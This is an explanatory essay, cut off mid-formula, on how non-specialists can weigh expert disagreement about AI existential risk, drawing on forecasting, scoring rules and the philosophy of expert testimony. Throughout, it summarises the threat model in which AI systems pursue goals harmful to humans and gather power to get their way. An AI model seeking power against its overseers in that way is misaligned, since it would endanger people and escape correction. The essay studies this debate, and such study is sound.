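# How non-specialists should calibrate confidence when evaluating expert arguments about AI risk

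## What a non-specialist is asked to judge

Some AI researchers think advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Others who know the technology just as well put the chance close to zero. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind current systems, have warned of the danger, while Yann LeCun, who worked on the same methods, dismisses it. Voters, officials and journalists still have to form a view, though most are non-specialists, people without the training or time to check the technical steps of an argument. Experts in other fields, such as chemists and economists, are non-specialists on this subject too. How confident a non-specialist should be in accepting or rejecting the warning is partly a question about expert testimony and partly one about forecasting.

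*Architects of Our Own Demise* (Roko, 2023), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, called for a halt to AI development and the destruction of the hardware behind it. A self-described "complete layperson", whose later comments carry the name David Gould, replied that year that he found the debate confusing. Some very smart people seemed to think the risk was basically zero, and others were very worried. Any argument he heard had therefore already persuaded some people who knew more than he did and failed to persuade others. He had considered weighing the arguments himself, but he doubted his own reasoning in this area, so he had to suspect a flaw in any argument, for or against, that better-equipped people had rejected.

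Carl Feynman, who works in AI and has worried about it since about 2003, answered that the subject is "not complicated or technical, if you explain it right". Gould told another commenter that he could spot a silly argument in a reasonable number of cases, but had not managed to do so in this one. Feynman's claim is true of only some steps of the argument.

### The basic case

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, wrote down the argument as she had met it in conversations and reading, in order to list its gaps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. She was also the main author of a firmer version from 2024, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*. Put together, the basic case for AI risk has four steps:

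1. Humanity builds superhuman AI: systems at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks, and substantially better at some.
2. At least some of these systems pursue goals, in the sense that they systematically choose actions that make some states of the world more probable than others.
3. Those goals are probably ones whose fulfilment would be about as bad for humans as extinction.
4. The systems are capable enough to get their way, either quickly or by gathering power and resources over time.

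The conclusion is that superhuman AI will probably bring about an extinction-level bad future by default, meaning if nobody takes special action against the danger. A person can accept every step of the outline and still expect things to go well, if they expect people to act.

In the 2022 version, the second step was that *any given* superhuman system would probably be goal-directed. The 2024 version weakened this to the claim that *some* would be. The weaker premise is easier to accept, but the argument then relies more on the fourth step, which has to hold even if there are only a few goal-directed systems among many harmless ones.

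Each step mixes questions that need technical knowledge with questions that don't:

| Step | Open to a general reader | Needs technical knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman AI | Whether competing firms and states would choose to build it | Whether known methods can reach that level |
| Goals | Whether customers would pay for systems that pursue goals on their own | Whether training produces goal-directed systems that nobody intended |
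| Bad goals | Whether "increase the company's revenue", pursued with great power and no scruples, would harm people | How far a trained system's goals stray from the intended ones |
| Getting their way | Whether intelligence beats money, allies and legal rights in a contest for power | How fast AI systems could improve themselves |

Grace is frank about the right-hand column, writing of the second step that she doesn't know what kind of system machine-learning training most naturally produces, and that perhaps somebody else does. The left-hand entry in the last row concerns how people and groups come to hold power. That is a matter of history, economics and politics, on which a machine-learning engineer has no special authority. So even someone with deep knowledge of neural networks is a non-specialist on perhaps half of the basic case.

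The table leaves out a further obstacle. AI Impacts holds that the argument's success depends on *how far* the systems' goals differ from ours and *how much* more capable they are than everyone else. A careful reader with no training can check that the steps connect, but doing so doesn't establish how large these differences are, and most of the serious objections to the basic case are about magnitudes.

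### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says they "believe in AI risk", or that they don't, may be judging any of four claims: that the conclusion is true, that the argument is sound, that the risk is worth attention, or that some particular policy is right. Confidence in one of these claims doesn't carry over to the others.

The conclusion can be true even if the argument is unsound. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) lists nine arguments besides the basic case. One is that AI might speed up the invention of other catastrophic technologies and put them within reach of more people. This argument doesn't assume that any AI system has goals of its own, so a decisive objection to the second step above would not refute it.

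Academic critics of the case are often careful to distinguish an unsupported claim from a false one. Much of the philosophical debate concerns a thesis that would support the third and fourth steps: power is useful for almost any goal, so capable AI agents would tend to seek it whatever their final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the work of two critics of that thesis, Gallow and Thorstad, as mainly negative, in that they find a lack of support for it, at least in a form strong enough to justify fears of catastrophe, but don't claim to offer a comprehensive case that it is false. A reader who concludes that philosophers have shown AI won't seek power has mistaken this lack of support for a disproof.

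Grace's conclusion shows the difference between the second claim and the third. After listing many gaps in the argument, she guesses that enough of the uncertainties might resolve in the dangerous direction to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she doesn't see how to conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely. An argument can fail as a proof and still raise the probability of its conclusion enough to matter. Even a successful argument wouldn't settle how much money or effort the problem should get. As AI Impacts notes, that depends on whether anyone can do much about it and on what other problems exist.

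The choice of policy is even further removed from the question of how likely catastrophe is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development and favour policies that would help across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one. They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for justifying laws, but it gives no reason to think catastrophe less probable. The uncertainty also applies to their own claim that restrictions would probably *increase* the risk. A reader commenting on the essay fairly asked how they could be confident of that if the whole subject is so uncertain.

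Gould's comment shows how naturally the claims merge. He wanted to know why experts disagree about the danger, and he wanted to know it before supporting a shutdown, but an answer to the first question would have left most of the second untouched. (Roko later added a note to the post reporting a significant change of mind "on this topic", without specifying which of the claims had moved.)

### Credence and the two kinds of evidence

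A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a person is well calibrated, about 90% of the claims they are 90% confident in turn out to be true.

Two kinds of evidence can change how confident someone is in a claim. First-order evidence is about the question itself, such as the steps of the basic case or the behaviour of AI systems in tests. Higher-order evidence is about who is likely to be right: track records, agreement among experts, incentives, and one's own competence. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* traces the term to papers that the philosopher Thomas Kelly published in 2005 and 2010. The usual example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, is disagreement. If an equally thoughtful and well-informed person reaches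 a different conclusion from the same evidence, that arguably gives one reason to suspect a mistake in one's own reasoning. Philosophers don't agree on an exact definition, so this report uses a broad one. By that definition, Gould's first comment is almost entirely higher-order, because he names people and what they believe but doesn't discuss any step of the argument.

The strength of a piece of evidence, of either kind, is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio multiplies the odds on the claim. Suppose a reader gives the basic case a 20% chance of being sound, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then learns that a famous researcher rejects it. Suppose also that such a rejection had a probability of 60% if the case is sound and 90% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. The odds fall to 1 to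 6, and the credence to about 14%. (The numbers are invented.)

Gould and another commenter who replied to him were in effect disagreeing about such a ratio. Gould expected experts to disagree much less when the arguments are good. He pointed to climate science, where most experts had come to agree within about fifteen years of a landmark 1979 report. If he is right, lasting disagreement about AI is evidence against the basic case. The other commenter thought that nearly every invention that changed the world had experts who said beforehand that it wouldn't work or wouldn't matter. If disagreement is that common whether or not an argument is sound, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the disagreement is very weak evidence. Neither of them had counted cases, so both were relying on impressions.

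### Scoring a credence

Forecasters grade credences with scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared gap between credence and outcome,

(credence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever in fact happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for every other, so higher is better. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) offers a plain reading of it: added up over many independent events, the log score measures how probable the forecaster said the whole actual run of outcomes was.

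Both rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, if the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is lowest when p equals q. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the proof for the log score.

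The two rules differ sharply in how they treat extreme confidence:

| Credence | Brier if it happens | Brier if it doesn't | Log if it happens | Log if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | −6.9 | −0.001 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | −4.6 | −0.01 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | −3.0 | −0.05 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |

Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 5% and 1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are close, at 0.90 and 0.98, but their log scores are further apart, at −3.0 and −4.6. The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, so someone who has already put a possibility at 5% risks little more by dismissing it altogether. The log penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the event approaches zero. A person who was 99% sure of a catastrophe that never comes gets the same score as one who gave 1% to a catastrophe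 that does.

*The problem with the Brier score* (2004) illustrates the weakness with an event whose true probability is 10%. One forecaster says 0% and another says 25%. Their expected Brier penalties are 0.10 and 0.1125, so the forecaster who called the event impossible scores better. Under the log score, that forecaster's expected score is minus infinity. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between a very low probability and an extremely low one matters, as it surely does for a question about extinction.

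But even the log score is poor at detecting forecasters who overestimate very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score. It is therefore almost impossible to detect someone who routinely says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that forecasters with only a rough range in mind should report its upper end. But as they concede in a note, the best report under a proper score is the mean of the range, so the incentive to report a high number is weaker than their inference suggests.

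### One event and a class of judgements

Calibration compares the probabilities someone states with how often the events happen, so nobody can be calibrated about a single event. If someone gives an event a 5% chance and it happens, they may have been badly wrong, or it may have been the one time in twenty. Forecasts of existential catastrophe are harder to check than forecasts of most single events, because nobody could check them if humanity died out.

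So the norm has to apply to a person's whole class of similar judgements. Someone who dismisses an expert argument with 99% confidence is committed to the claim that about one in a hundred of the arguments they dismiss with the same confidence, and on the same sort of grounds, should turn out to be right. That claim is testable in principle, though testing it takes more cases than people tend to think. A person whose confident dismissals are correct only 95% of the time still has a 36% chance of getting twenty in a row right, and could easily feel infallible as a result.

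The hard part is choosing the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this, because skill at predicting elections doesn't show skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is just as far removed from anything forecasters have shown they can predict. For a non-specialist, the nearest class is probably something like "confident verdicts on technical arguments outside my own field", and few people have kept a record of those.

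An extreme credence doesn't always need a personal track record behind it. One can put the chance of an alien landing next year far below 1% because a great many years have passed without one. Astronomers can give a very low probability for a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have counted thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate from them. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither a usable set of past cases nor a tested theory for AI. They make this point against people who call the risk high, but it applies equally to a credence of one in a million. Rose Hadshar reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 review of the evidence that AI systems might seek power for ends their makers never intended. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes her conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident that this poses a large existential risk, and equally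 hard to be extremely confident that it poses none.

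## How to judge experts whose arguments you cannot check

Gould's difficulty is a standard one in philosophy. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls it the novice/two-expert problem: two apparent experts contradict each other, and the listener either has no opinions in their field or doesn't trust those opinions enough to choose between them. Alvin Goldman asked whether such a listener, while remaining a novice, can have good reason to believe one expert over the other. He was answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who had held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a novice can lack all of an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. He suggested five places to look for them:

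1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
2. the agreement of further experts
3. appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

### Arguments, numbers, credentials and interests

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into *esoteric* ones, whose truth a novice can't judge from personal knowledge, and *exoteric* ones, whose truth a novice may be able to judge. If enough of an argument is exoteric, the novice can accept the conclusion because the premises hold and support it. If not, the novice can judge indirectly, by how the experts perform in debate. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never rebuts in return, the novice can take this as a sign that the first expert knows more, even without being able to tell whether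 the rebuttals are any good.

Novices can evaluate arguments about AI risk more easily than those in many other disputes, because they can judge several questions in the basic case without specialist knowledge, such as whether firms would choose to build superhuman AI. The indirect route, judging experts by how they perform in debate, is less promising. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that it rewards preparation and rhetoric, and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. Goldman also warns about well-coached witnesses. A more basic problem in the AI dispute is that the two sides often don't answer each other at all. Aryeh Englander, whose doctoral research is on how likely these risks are, complains in *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* that many people who argue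 loudly against a position clearly haven't considered the case for it carefully.

Englander finds concessions more useful. Many sceptics about AI risk seem to him to implicitly grant much of what the people warning about it claim, and this has strongly influenced his estimates. This is reasonable, because a critic has a strong incentive to deny a claim that helps the other side and will probably do so if a good reply exists. Critics are therefore more likely to concede a claim if it is true. A novice can also notice a concession without following the technical details, though Englander allows that he may have misread some. But a concession supports only the step of the argument it concerns. A critic who grants that superhuman AI is possible may still deny that its goals would be bad for us.

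Goldman's main warning about counting experts is that agreement adds evidence only if the experts reached it at least partly independently. An expert who would have followed a colleague whether or not the colleague was right adds no evidence. Goldman also thinks a novice can't simply side with a modest majority, because the minority may be more reliable or more independent.

Before non-specialists can defer to the majority of experts on AI risk, they have to decide who counts as an expert. AI safety researchers have thought about the question the most, but as Englander points out, they went into the field because the risk worried them, and working on it may have biased them since. AI researchers in general are a broader group, but many of them have barely looked at the arguments. They are also a selected group, since anyone who came to believe that AI would probably kill people had a reason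 not to spend a career making it more capable. Asking theologians whether God exists raises a similar problem, because most of them wouldn't have taken up the subject without believing. Since more than one group is a defensible choice, a reader can pick the one whose majority already agrees with him and claim to be deferring to experts.

Credentials should help a non-specialist choose which experts to consider, because they record what earlier experts thought of a person. They are less help when experts with the same credentials disagree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks, but they disagree about the danger of AI. The award is good evidence that all three understand the technology, but it doesn't show which of them is right about the danger. Levy finds excellent credentials on both sides of other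 lasting disputes. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the "merchants of doubt" who worked to obscure the science of smoking and climate change.

Credentials also cover only part of the question. Philosophers, following Nathan Ballantyne, call it *epistemic trespassing* when experts judge matters outside their own field. No discipline covers the whole basic case for AI risk, so almost everyone who confidently accepts or rejects it is trespassing on at least one step.

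To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He argues that a novice who has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none of bias in the other, and nothing else to go on should trust the unbiased one more. This rule only helps when the evidence of bias differs between the experts, and in the AI dispute each side can point to the other's interests. Researchers with shares in an AI company gain if the public thinks AI is safe, while those who live on grants for AI safety gain if it doesn't.

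It can be unclear which way an expert's interests bias what he says. When the head of an AI company says that the technology might end the world, he may be speaking against his interest, since the warning invites regulation. Or he may be serving it, since the warning advertises the product's power and may lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. A drug company plainly wants good results for its drug, so readers know which way to correct for its bias. When they don't know the direction of a bias, they can't correct for it, and it is probably sensible to give such statements less weight, whichever conclusion they support.

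### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but checking whether an expert was right in the past seems to require knowledge that novices lack. His solution is that a statement only experts can assess at one time may become one that anyone can check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If a person keeps getting such predictions right, and the questions have too many possible answers for lucky guesses, novices can infer that the person knows something they don't.

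Whether neural networks would ever amount to much was once a question for specialists, but now anyone can try a chatbot and see that it works. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all deserve credit for backing the approach when many colleagues didn't. But because they share this success, a novice can't use it to decide which of them to believe about the risk of human extinction from AI.

Non-specialists can check a predicted eclipse by watching for it, but they will be able to check the central prediction of the basic case for AI risk only when it is too late to use the answer. Until then, they have to rely on related predictions, such as how soon AI systems would acquire some ability, and assume that success there carries over. That assumption is partly justified, because someone whose picture of AI has repeatedly led to wrong predictions about the next few years has probably got something wrong that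 matters for later years too. But skill at one kind of question is only weak evidence of skill at another, just as a good record of predicting elections would be only weak evidence that a forecaster was right about an alien landing.

Reviewing one person's record is also easy to do badly, because the reviewer chooses which predictions to include. Suppose a good forecaster is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a guesser 50% of the time. The good forecaster has about a 41% chance of getting exactly four out of five right and the guesser about 16%, so that score is 2.6 times as likely for the good forecaster. This is useful evidence if the person answered only those five questions or if they are a fair sample. But if the person made twenty predictions, an admirer could find at least four successes in the guesser's record more than 99% of the time, and a hostile reviewer could find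 at least four failures in the good forecaster's record 59% of the time. A list of hits or misses therefore shows very little unless the compiler says how many predictions the person made in total. It also needs a comparison with what other people were predicting at the time, since a poor record may still be the best available.

Huang notes in *Track Records* that laypeople rarely see an expert's past beliefs and usually can't assess the ones they do see. Huang then uses a computer simulation to show that problems remain even without these difficulties. In the simulation, agents try to work out how often a coin lands heads, choosing from six possible answers between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2. Each agent tosses the coin once per round, and some handle their evidence more accurately than others. Everyone can see everyone else's complete record of predictions, graded with a version of the Brier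 score.

In the comparison version, agents form their beliefs only from their own tosses. Over 100 rounds, the agents with the most accurate beliefs come to have the highest standing in the community. In the main version, agents also move their beliefs towards the average opinion of those with the best records so far. This makes the community less accurate on average and makes standing a much poorer guide to who is right.

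One reason is that early records are mostly luck, so the first people to attract a following may not have earned it. If thirty people guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, the chance that at least one of them gets all five right is 61%. The other reason is that, as everybody then moves towards the early leaders, opinions become so similar that later results can't separate the good judges from the bad. Huang's example is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and two agents who put the figure at 0.70 and 0.72. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.0004 per toss. By a rough calculation, the better agent would need more than 5,000 tosses to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

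Overall accuracy improved markedly when agents ignored each other's opinions for the first 50 rounds, and improved less when half the agents chose their informants at random. The result depends on how quickly agents start consulting whoever succeeds early. Huang describes a similar model by Bruner and Holman in which agents learn more slowly whom to consult, and the most reliable agents do become the most influential.

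Huang's simulation gives a reason for caution about people whose reputation on AI rests on a few early predictions, whether they foresaw rapid progress or the end of an earlier wave of excitement. If their admirers then adopted their other views, the admirers' agreement isn't independent evidence for those views. The simulation models scientists who learn from each other, however, so it doesn't show how often laypeople pick the wrong expert.

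### Setting one's own judgement aside

In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip describes a "strong view" on which non-specialists who can identify experts on a matter should set aside their own judgement entirely and believe what the experts say. He attributes this view to Michael Huemer, Linda Zagzebski and Thomas Grundmann, among others. Huemer presents it as an alternative to critical thinking, arguing that ordinary people shouldn't even try to weigh the first-order evidence on disputed public issues. Zagzebski treats an expert's word as a reason that *replaces* one's other reasons, whereas most people would add it to them.

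Grundmann, in a later work also called *Experts*, explains how a reason could do that. When I recognise that an expert has more evidence than I do and reasons better from it, I get a reason to believe what the expert says and a higher-order reason to think that departing from it based on my own evidence would be a mistake. My own reasons then lose their force, though they haven't become false.

The main argument for the strong view is that complete deference may be more accurate in practice. A perfect reasoner might give his own judgement a small weight alongside the expert's, but real people overrate their own judgement, and someone who means to give it 5% of the weight may end up giving it 50%. The loss from complete deference can also be small. If the experts say 10% and I would say 60%, giving my own opinion 5% of the weight in an average only moves the answer to 12.5%.

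Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection, as Worsnip reports it, is that experts sometimes say obviously absurd things. If laypeople may reject those claims, they never fully set aside their own judgement. Worsnip thinks this objection applies more strongly to a single expert than to a near-consensus, since many scientific truths sound absurd to outsiders. A feeling of absurdity is an especially poor guide to AI risk. The idea that machines could cause human extinction sounds absurd to many people, but most accurate descriptions of the present would also have sounded absurd to someone living in 1900.

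Huemer advises suspending judgement when experts disagree widely, because it is hubris for an outsider to think he can find an answer that the experts collectively can't find with the evidence available. Grundmann doubts that track records or debating performance help laypeople much. He tells them instead to rely on science as an institution that selects competent people, so long as it is working properly, and then to follow the scientists' consensus. When experts disagree widely, his method gives much the same result as Huemer's advice, because there is no consensus to follow.

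The strong view therefore rules out both confident acceptance and confident dismissal of AI risk. People who side with LeCun or Hinton because he is an expert are no longer deferring to the experts, since they have picked one and ignored others with equal credentials. But the strong view doesn't supply a probability. Suspending judgement is compatible with acting as though the risk were 1% or 30%, and the two would justify very different policies. A voter or official who suspends judgement still has to act, and even doing nothing assumes something about how large the risk is.

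Experts who disagree about extinction may agree on particular steps in the argument, such as the claim that engineers can't yet reliably verify a system's goals, so non-specialists can get a little further by deferring one step at a time. Some questions in the dispute, though, aren't for technical experts to settle. Worsnip points out that an epidemiologist has no special authority on how to balance infection against loneliness or a child's lost schooling. Similarly, a computer scientist has no special authority on how large a chance of catastrophe is worth accepting to get new medicines.

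### Epistemic modesty

A more moderate position, which its defenders call *epistemic modesty*, is that people should give expert opinion heavy weight but need not stop examining arguments. The main argument for it is that you should give your own conclusions the weight an outsider would give them. If a stranger told you he had spent an evening reading about AI risk and concluded that it was nonsense, you would hardly change your mind. If you then spent an evening reading and reached the same conclusion, an outsider would have as much reason to be impressed by you as you had to be impressed by the stranger.

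Englander gives two such reasons in his own case. Many people who are at least as intelligent as he is and know much more about the subject disagree with him, and his opinion keeps changing according to whatever he happens to be reading. He gives a probability of between 5% and 95% that AI will reach or exceed human level at tasks such as strategic planning and scientific research within 10 to 40 years. If that happens, he puts the probability of a permanent catastrophe between 0.1% and 95%. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range for catastrophe by that route from 1 in 20,000 to about 90%.

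His range still excludes some common opinions, such as that a catastrophe is certain, or that its chance is one in a million even if the technology arrives. He says he would change his estimate if he found a good reason to trust one group of experts over another, or evidence that he has misunderstood what the dispute is about. He would also give weight to an expert who has plainly considered the arguments against their own position, especially one who disagrees with close associates. He would hardly change his estimate because someone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI is extremely dangerous.

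He is much stricter about ordinary, first-order arguments. Anyone who wants to persuade him with one must also explain convincingly why all the experts on the other side haven't properly considered it. This protects him from clever arguments that are wrong, but a new and correct argument would also fail the test until somebody found out what the experts thought of it. He partly addresses this problem by inviting people to publish their arguments and see what replies they get, which makes sense for someone who can wait and who reads the replies.

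The weakness of modesty is that people who distrust their own judgement still have to use it. Englander has to decide who the experts are, which of them are biased, and who has considered whose arguments, which he admits is the tricky part. To decide who has considered whose arguments, he relies on his own reading of a difficult literature. But these are questions about people and texts, where ordinary experience probably helps more than it does in machine learning.

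### Trusting one's own reasoning

When Feynman answers Gould that the subject isn't really technical, he assumes that a careful reader can work through the argument and believe the result. One reason to think so is that people can see how they reached their own opinion. Experts often state only their conclusions, and even a published paper doesn't show which alternatives its author never considered. If I know that I made a rough numerical estimate and looked for counterexamples, but don't know whether the expert did either, I have some information in my favour.

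Expertise and good judgement may not always go together. Some habits of reasoning help in almost any field, such as distinguishing correlation from causation, or estimating a risk at "about 10%" rather than calling it "high". Experts vary in these habits just as other people do. On a question that no discipline covers, like AI risk, these habits may matter more than specialised knowledge.

Most people who consider themselves good reasoners have never checked whether they are, which weakens the usual reply that all this supports trusting *good* reasoners. Someone impressed by his own methods should ask whether experts who have studied the subject for twenty years might use the same methods and know more. A record of predicting more accurately than the experts would answer that question. Without one, his claim to better judgement is untested.

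Another defence of independent thought is that the group needs it even when the individual doesn't benefit. Worsnip traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that people find errors in accepted opinion only if somebody challenges it. The Condorcet jury theorem expresses it mathematically. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to 60% if 100 of them copy the other one. Deference can also make people more dependent on experts, because those who never assess arguments don't learn how.

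Worsnip notes that these benefits don't obviously make it rational for one person to believe his own conclusion over the experts'. Society may gain from my holding a belief even if I lack good evidence for it. People can also contribute to the debate without being confident in the side they argue for. A student can pursue an unpopular argument energetically, because that is how people learn and how new ideas get tested, and still give something close to the experts' average when asked for a probability to act on.

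### Epistemic learned helplessness

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues that most people, most of the time, are mistaken to change their minds in response to a good argument. As a young man he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously correct, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks. They were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky, and their theories contradicted one another, so he knew that false theories about ancient history could convince him. He decided to believe the professors and to stop listening to arguments on the subject.

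Alexander points out that if a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, convincingness is no evidence either way. Sound and unsound arguments are then equally likely to convince me, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and my credence should not change. The table below uses invented figures for a person who starts with a 20% credence that an argument is sound and who finds sound arguments convincing 90% of the time.

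| How often unsound arguments convince this person | Credence if the argument convinces | Credence if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 30% | 43% | 3% |

In the first row, failing to be convinced is also worthless as evidence. Someone who has given up on telling good arguments from bad ones has no basis for dismissing an argument or for accepting it. Alexander overlooks this when he says that, in practice, he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the argument was right. With a ratio of 1, he should keep the credence he started with, so 20% would stay at 20%.

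The premise is most likely to hold when the reader can't check the steps and skilled advocates have polished the false arguments. It is more likely still when the reader meets only the most persuasive of these arguments because the clumsy ones never find an audience. It fails where the reader can catch mistakes. Alexander applies the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reason in most other cases. The basic case for AI risk includes some steps that a general reader can check and some that they can't. Their conviction is some evidence about how firms will behave, but almost none about the inner workings of neural networks.

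Readers can test the premise on themselves much as Alexander did, by reading the best case for AI risk and then the best case against it. If each seems decisive until they read the other, as happened to Englander, their ratio on this subject is close to 1. Alexander could fall back on what nearly all professors believe about the Bronze Age, but there is no such consensus about AI, so someone who stops listening to arguments about it keeps whatever opinion they had when they stopped.

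If everyone adopted the policy, nobody would correct shared errors. Alexander accepts this, and is glad that some people never learn the helplessness, because only they can discover that something basic is wrong and make others willing to consider it. He also observes that what sounds too weird to consider depends on where one grew up, and that in some circles the weird belief is that astrology doesn't work.

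A law student commenting on the essay gave an example that also counts against simple deference. In the early twentieth century, supporters of compulsory sterilisation had very convincing legal and scientific arguments. The US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*. Only Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. A citizen who followed either the arguments or the eminent judges would have reached the wrong conclusion. Stubbornly refusing to listen would have helped only someone who already opposed sterilisation.

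Alexander's favoured model is medicine, where individual doctors ignore exciting new studies until institutions have evaluated them. This works because someone else does the evaluating, so a non-specialist can reasonably ignore arguments about AI risk if other people test them and he can find out what they concluded.

### Whether to give up on the problem

Levy thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice/two-expert problem, because every item on Goldman's list takes expertise to apply. To judge whether a consensus is suspiciously uniform, for example, a novice has to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on each other, which differs between glaciology and computational linguistics. Judging a track record often requires settling a dispute about what counts as success. Years after the 2008 recession, researchers still disagreed about whether it raised or lowered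 death rates. A novice who makes such judgements is doing what experts do when they trespass outside their own field, but with even less preparation. Learning that an opinion was formed this way is a reason to distrust it.

Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria all the time, but he thinks they use them to extend trust they already have. A reader of the *New York Times* and a viewer of Fox News both believe the experts their outlet presents, and both respond sensibly to the cues they get, such as a caption with a university's name. If one of them ends up misinformed about the climate, it is usually because they started out trusting the wrong sources, not because they failed to check credentials.

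Levy's account describes the AI dispute well. Many people first heard of the risk from a particular writer, friend or online community, and they judge later experts by how well they agree with that source. The same is true of people who first heard of it from a scornful columnist. To apply Levy's account, non-specialists can ask themselves whether the evidence they now have about the experts would have been enough to change their minds if they had met the other side first. If not, that evidence is weak, however much of it there is.

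Levy's argument is less successful against a person who only wants a credence. Goldman says in a note that he is asking about giving *greater credence* to one expert as well as about accepting an expert's view outright. Giving one expert greater credence requires only evidence with a likelihood ratio somewhat different from 1, which a critic's concession or a pattern of failed predictions can provide without settling who is right. Levy could answer that estimating the ratio also takes expertise, and for large ratios he is probably right. But in a dispute that has lasted for years, the ratios available to outsiders are likely to be small because, as Levy himself remarks, when a criterion gives a clear answer, people have usually applied it already and the dispute has ended.

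Levy would replace the criteria with a better environment for trust. When trade spread beyond people who knew each other, buyers and sellers could no longer rely on personal reputation, so trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules developed in its place. He wants equivalents for knowledge, so that reliable sources reach more people and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. Such institutions already exist for climate change, and a layperson who trusts them can be highly confident without checking anything. AI risk has no comparable body of settled findings for institutions to endorse, so a non-specialist who is just as confident about it, in either direction, can't have got that confidence from trusting such institutions.

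## Telling someone who has tested an argument from someone who repeats it

Most non-specialists hear about AI risk from other non-specialists. Someone who knows twenty people who accept the basic case, or twenty who laugh at it, might find the number impressive. How much evidence these opinions add to the experts' opinions depends on what each person did with the argument before passing it on. People *filter* an argument when they test it and accept it only if it passes, so their acceptance depends partly on whether it is sound. People *repeat* an argument when they pass it on and would have done so whether or not it was sound.

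### When a second believer adds evidence

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has already taken the guru's opinion into account learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are. Rumours work the same way, since hearing a story from a fourth person adds nothing if all four accepted it uncritically from the same source. Goldman calls such a follower a *non-discriminating reflector*. If E is the expert, F the follower and H the claim, F is a non-discriminating reflector of E on H when

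P(F believes H | E believes H, and H is true) = P(F believes H | E believes H, and H is false).

To see why this follower adds nothing, take the likelihood ratio for both people believing H. It is the product of two ratios:

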